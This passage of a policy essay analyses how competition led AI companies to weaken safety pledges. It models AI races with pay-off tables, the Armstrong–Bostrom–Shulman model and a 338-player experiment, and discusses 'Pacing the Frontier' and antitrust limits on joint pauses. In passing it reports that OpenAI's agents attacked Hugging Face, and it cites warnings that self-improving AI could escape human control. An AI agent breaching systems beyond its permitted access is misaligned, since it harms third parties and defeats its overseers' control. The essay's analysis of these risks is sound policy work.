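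Anthropic's conduct since then partly supports its defence. It refused the Pentagon's terms two days after it dropped the pledge, and it kept Mythos from the public until June. So a company can withhold a model without having promised to. But Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if it were behind.

### The critics

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had anticipated such a change in July 2024, when they argued that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate lost returns. Gallagher thought that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warned in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which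 encourages companies to loosen them again.

Other critics thought the original promise had focused on the wrong harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud and everyday chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Khlaaf described the company as dropping a "veneer of safety".

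Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Companies that never promised to pause could not have weakened such a promise, and the four that did had the best overall grades in the institute's index.

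On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

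The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. The group is divided on AI. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of building AI faster. Some signatories have commercial interests in AI, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. This range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but it also means many of them would disagree about what a safe company should do.

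Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, since Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan explained it to a national magazine. "Quietly" better describes the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote just before California's law took effect. Gallagher pointed out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

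The organisers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company. Such criticism makes false claims of safety riskier for firms, which helps buyers, but, like California's penalties, it may also lead other developers to promise less.

Critics also disagree about the remedy. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, just as a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes them for American company accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too quickly for officials to define good standards, and that California was right to leave the details to engineers.

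### Cheap practices and costly ones

If rivals copy profitable safety practices and undercut firms that adopt unprofitable ones, cheap practices that outsiders can see should spread and costly ones should fade. The table sorts six practices by rough judgements of cost and visibility.

| Practice | Cost to the firm | Visible to outsiders? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Low | Yes | Spread widely, then became law in California |
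| Letting CAISI test models before release | Fairly low | Partly | Five developers agreed |
| Protecting model weights | High | Hardly | Eleven of 16 companies disclosed nothing that earned credit |
| Storing business customers' data | High | Yes | OpenAI declined to follow and Anthropic relaxed its rule |
| Refusing military work | High | Yes | Four companies abandoned their bans between 2024 and 2026 |
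| Promising to pause | Very high once a model nears a threshold | Yes | Four companies weakened or dropped it |

The evidence mostly fits the pattern. Companies backed away from costly practices even when outsiders could see them, and from the promise to pause as it became more expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies that reversed their bans on military work, though changing views about national security may explain those reversals as well as competition does. The protection of model weights can't be used to test the pattern, because outsiders can't see whether companies have improved their security.

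Some costly safety practices have survived. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although that also protected its customers and so its sales. Anthropic's strict biology filters are harder to explain by self-interest, because they mainly protect people who aren't its customers and, by Amodei's account, cost it customers. Anthropic may be able to bear this loss because few of its customers are biologists.

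Anyone who already knows which safety practices survived will be tempted to call them cheap, which would let the explanation fit any outcome. Predictions made in advance would test it better. If the explanation is right, other developers will soon publish risk reports like the public ones Anthropic added in February 2026, even where no law requires it, because such reports are cheap and visible. Anthropic will also weaken the safeguards it still promises to apply alone, which will cost more as its models improve, unless its rivals adopt the same ones or a law requires them.

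## What the pay-offs imply for a race to build AI

Companies may drop a safeguard because their rivals lack it, even if they would all earn more if they all kept it. The imaginary developer and its equally large rival are in this position with the misuse classifier. The table shows how each firm's yearly profit changes.

| | Rival uses the classifier | Rival stays at the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
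| **Developer uses the classifier** | Each gains $30m | Developer loses $20m, rival gains $50m |
| **Developer stays at the legal minimum** | Developer gains $50m, rival loses $20m | No change for either |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more without the classifier. It gets $50 million instead of $30 million if the rival uses one, and nothing instead of a $20 million loss if the rival doesn't. The rival faces the same choice, so both stay at the minimum and earn nothing, though each would have made $30 million if both had used a classifier. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

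The dilemma exists only if an accident would cost each firm between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. The classifier cuts the yearly chance of an accident by two percentage points, so its expected yearly saving is 2% of what an accident would cost the firm. If both firms use it, both gain if that saving exceeds the classifier's $100 million cost, which requires an accident to cost each firm more than $5 billion. A firm that uses it alone also loses $50 million to its rival, which raises the threshold to the $7.5 billion found earlier.

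| Cost of an accident to the firm | Both use the classifier | Only one uses it | What firms do if they care only about profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4bn (below $5bn) | Each loses $20m | It loses $70m, its rival gains $50m | Neither uses it, and neither wants an agreement |
| $6.5bn ($5bn to $7.5bn) | Each gains $30m | It loses $20m, its rival gains $50m | Neither uses it, though both would gain from an agreement |
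| $9bn (above $7.5bn) | Each gains $80m | It gains $30m, its rival gains $50m | Both use it unprompted |

Fiercer competition widens the middle range of accident costs, where both firms gain from an agreement to use the classifier but neither gains by using it alone. If false alarms drove away twice as much profit, a firm would gain from acting alone only if an accident cost it more than $10 billion. Shared blame also widens the range. If an accident at one firm also costs the other a tenth as much, each benefits from its rival's classifier, so an agreement starts to pay at about $4.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

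Nobody knows how much a serious accident would cost a real developer. After plane crashes, airlines' shareholders bore only a small part of the harm, so a developer's loss may be well below the middle range. If so, AI companies would turn down even a legal and perfectly enforced agreement, because it would lose them money. People outside the firms would still want the classifier, since it saves them far more than it costs the firms.

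### How a race makes teams less careful

The two firms in this example expect to keep sharing a market. If the first company to build very powerful AI would win nearly everything, each firm would have a much stronger reason to hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

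When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so cutting corners is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team holds back only if that is at least as much, so the safest level at which the leader still wins is

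s = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and full hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility halves, the chance falls to 60%.

When the teams know nothing about skill, not even their own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ ÷ (n × e), or 1 if that is lower. A team benefits from a safer AI of its own only if it wins, which has a chance of 1 in n, so more competitors make safety less valuable to it. With μ equal to 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

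| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Half hostility, no knowledge of skill | 0% | 60% |
| Half hostility, full knowledge | 42% | 67% |
| Full hostility, no knowledge of skill | 50% | 80% |
| Full hostility, full knowledge | 67% | 83% |

More teams, more hostility and more knowledge each raise the danger. The average lead also shrinks from a third to a sixth as the number of teams grows from two to five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called the effect of knowledge surprising. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front.

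Developers publish benchmark scores from which rivals can tell almost exactly how close they are. Anthropic did this when it announced Mythos. In the model, publishing such results makes a race more dangerous. This doesn't imply that companies should hide their safety practices, because the model deals with what they know about each other's skill, not each other's precautions.

In this model, a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing, yet teams still take the risk. Raising the accident cost can therefore solve the problem for two firms that share a market but fail in a race where losing is almost as bad as disaster. The model leaves out customers, courts and governments, and each team chooses only once, so its percentages are not forecasts.

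### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated underinvestment in safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They listed five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change a number in the two-firm table:

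- **Shared upside:** both firms gain more than $30 million when both use the classifier.
- **Low exposure:** a firm that uses it alone loses less than $20 million.
- **Low advantage:** a firm that leaves its rival to be careful alone gains less than $50 million.
- **Shared downside:** both firms lose something when neither uses it.
- **High trust:** each firm expects the other to cooperate.

If the two firms chose only once, trust alone would not help them, because a developer certain that its rival would use the classifier would still earn $20 million more by leaving it out. Trust matters when they choose every year and can respond to each other. A firm that secretly switches off its classifier then gains $20 million a year until the other notices, and afterwards loses $30 million a year because both return to the minimum. At an interest rate of 10%, cheating loses money overall if the rival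 notices within nine years.

This calculation is too optimistic for a race, because a company that cheats may gain a lasting lead. If one year of cheating brought a one-off gain of more than about $280 million, no threat to return to the minimum would deter a company from cheating. Companies that expect AI to speed up its own development have reason to think a short lead could be worth far more than that.

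*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, uses an evolutionary model to study how timing affects a race in which teams compete repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies that earned others more. If the prize is close, teams that ignore safety win, and society is worse off. But private and public interest conflict only for some combinations of risk and timing, just as the two-firm dilemma exists only between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. For other combinations, regulation may achieve nothing or hold back useful work. In a 2022 follow-up, Han and colleagues let teams choose whether to sign binding safety promises, and punished those that broke them. This worked better than punishing every risky team. Most of the safety promises that AI companies have weakened since 2025 carried no punishment for breaking them.

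### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival also earned 2.4 points immediately, whereas two Safe players earned 1 point each.

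The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so it lasted nine on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who finished first or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

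These rules give the following average earnings:

| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against an always Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But even at 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and earn a high average of about 99 points.

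Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers also looked at how each game unfolded. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 84% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Players who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it.

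The effect of the opponent's choice is better supported than the effect of being ahead, which was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. Neither effect was predicted in advance, and the choices in each round depend on everything that happened before it, so the figures do not establish cause. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas a careless developer also endangers strangers. They were also online volunteers, not managers answerable to investors, and a company's board might be more cautious than they were or much less so.

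The result still fits AI companies' written policies. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, which corresponds to choosing Unsafe after an opponent does.

Researchers have also had language models play such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reported that models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as groups grew from three to five players, although the theory of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests they would. But the models are a poor substitute for people, because they sometimes lost track of the game even when they recalled the rules correctly, and rewording the same situation could change how they played.

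### Whether a careful firm should lead

Anthropic's founders thought that a careful company could change how its rivals behave by competing with them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented staff, and published risk analyses help the public hold every company to account. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, Amodei wrote, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

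Amodei acknowledged a weakness in the theory. A leading company has more influence, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". The effect also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. So the case for leading depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence draws others into that race as well as into one for better standards. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", which makes them a poor return for drawing others into the race to superintelligence, particularly as a company can also set an example from second place. Job candidates might also name a safety practice to impress Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

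In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two fully hostile teams with skills of 0.9 and 0.5 face a 60% chance of disaster, because the lead is 0.4. If a third team that is determined to be careful enters with a skill of 1.0, it leads the 0.9 team by only 0.1, so it can win only by accepting a 90% chance of disaster. To make the race safer than before, it would need a lead of more than 0.4.

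If the newcomer enters at 0.8 instead, the effect depends on how much it minds losing. If it is fully hostile, it reduces the leader's safety to 0.1. If its hostility is 0.2, it would not cut corners to overtake, so the danger stays at 60%. A careful firm therefore makes the race no worse if it is far ahead or content to come second. But a company that builds AI because it thinks its rivals would do so recklessly is unlikely to accept second place. The engineer who wrote to former colleagues on leaving Anthropic described staff who needed to think badly of competitors to justify racing them.

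OpenAI's charter contains the kind of promise that would reduce hostility. The company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival qualified.

The model leaves out Amodei's main premise, that companies learn from and imitate one another. If Anthropic's example persuaded every rival to accept outside inspectors, for instance, the race might become safer even if it also became closer. Evidence on imitation is therefore more useful than the model for judging his argument, and the events of 2026 provide some.

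### The call to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on AI that designs its own successors. The institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said the company would not do so alone, because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to deliberate.

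Staff at competing laboratories took up the idea the next month. More than 1,100 people signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement asked for technical and political tools that would make slowing down possible, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported. It did not call for a pause. Amodei signed it, as did Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who went further than the text and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

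The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the subject urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach that had affected him "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training because of it. In early September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

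In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

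The plan had three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Each company | All of it |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Nothing |
| An understanding with authoritarian states, as far as possible | Governments | Nothing |

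This division is roughly what we would expect from the two-firm table. Evaluators cost little and repel few customers, so a company can admit them without losing much, even if its rivals don't. A company that slows down alone could lose its place in the race. Admitting evaluators also makes slowing down easier, because a company won't keep to a limit for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

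Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted by Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. But a firm that planned to keep racing could easily make such a statement too, because it would gain if the others slowed down.

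Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusted the proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to keep the firms in their current order. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

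The accord gives the "Race to the Top" some support. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, little more than two weeks after Anthropic had committed to them. But the government brought the companies together, so the practice did not spread through imitation alone. The practice also placed little burden on the companies, and the accord did not limit how fast any of them could develop AI.

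It is hard to tell whether the laboratories slowed down in the autumn. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released strong new models in October and November, though OpenAI also shelved one and said stricter requirements were delaying releases. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast at a slower pace, so a new model does not prove that a company ignored what it had said. Nobody has published a measure of how fast the companies would otherwise have moved.

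By November Amodei was asking for a law. The second essay proposed five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. He had already written in January that competition would make it harder to deal with the risks of AI acting on its own, and "I believe the only solution is legislation". Lockwood copied that passage into online reading notes.

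### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

AI companies that agreed to slow down together might break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main such law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that a court might treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

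Felstead applied the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and notifies the others, which stop work on similar ones. Work resumes when the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
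- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is highest.

The promises, notices and checks that would keep a pause in place would also be the best evidence that competitors made an agreement. Safety may not excuse such an agreement. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company that lost an antitrust suit could have to pay three times the damages, and several state attorneys general could sue as well.

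Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies had publicly agreed with one another, which is weaker than a contract, and the suit may fail. Even so, the suit gives every other company's lawyers a reason to advise silence.

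AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The response was hostile, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

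Others thought the companies needed less help than they claimed. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, argued that existing law already allows several kinds of joint safety work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Sharing incidents and test methods restricts nobody's sales, so it should be easier to defend than a pause. For the cases in between, Felstead proposed in an earlier Lawfare article that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance in which they undertake to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies had published guidance on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew it in 2024. By June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into whether to replace it.

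### What each remedy changes

Each remedy for the two firms' dilemma changes different pay-offs. The table below compares every case with today's position, in which neither firm uses the classifier and an accident costs each of them $6.5 billion. The fine, the payment and the legal risk are invented.

| | Both use the classifier | One uses it: that firm | One uses it: its rival | Neither uses it |
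|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +$30m | −$20m | +$50m | 0 |
| A law requires it, with an expected fine of $30m a year | +$30m | −$20m | +$20m | −$30m |
| Courts add $2bn to the cost of an accident | +$10m | −$40m | −$10m | −$60m |
| A verified agreement, under which a firm that cheats pays the other $30m | +$30m | +$10m | +$20m | 0 |
| The same agreement with a 1% yearly chance of a $3bn antitrust judgment | 0 | −$20m | −$10m | −$30m |

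**A higher legal minimum** works if the expected fine is more than the $20 million a year that a firm gains by cheating. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small for that, unless the state counts many violations. Europe's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a firm of this size, which is enough if the chance of being caught exceeds 7% a year. A law can also require safeguards that firms would never agree to because an accident costs them less than $5 billion. A legal minimum fails if it covers the wrong company, as Laufer and colleagues found with weak minimums for businesses that adapt models, or if it cannot reach one of the rivals. An American firm with an unregulated Chinese competitor faces the same pay-offs as the lone careful firm. Amodei proposed both talks with China and export controls, which limit how much business such a competitor can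 take.

**Liability** makes accidents more expensive, so each firm wants the classifier whatever the other does. Every extra $1 billion that an accident costs a firm adds $20 million a year to the classifier's value. Liability is the only remedy in the table that needs no inspectors and no agreement, although both firms end up worse off than if they had agreed voluntarily. Amodei wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought liability could not be enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". Liability helps least in a disaster too large for any company to pay for and in a race for a single prize. In such a race, teams in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman accept a risk of losing everything.

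Verified agreements benefit the firms only when they would gain by acting together, which here means an accident cost above $5 billion. Checks must be quick as well as accurate, because a firm that secretly trains a much better model may not care what happens after its rivals find out. Anthropic has said that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, verify one another, and agree in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Unverified appeals have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

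**Antitrust protection** removes the legal risk in the last row of the table, which would otherwise cancel the whole benefit of agreeing, but it does not by itself make anyone more careful. A broad exemption would also permit much more profitable agreements. If the two firms used it to raise prices by 1% and kept their customers, each would gain $100 million a year, over three times what it would gain from the classifier. Felstead therefore opposed a general exemption and wanted a narrow one with conditions. A statute requiring companies to stop at defined danger levels would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
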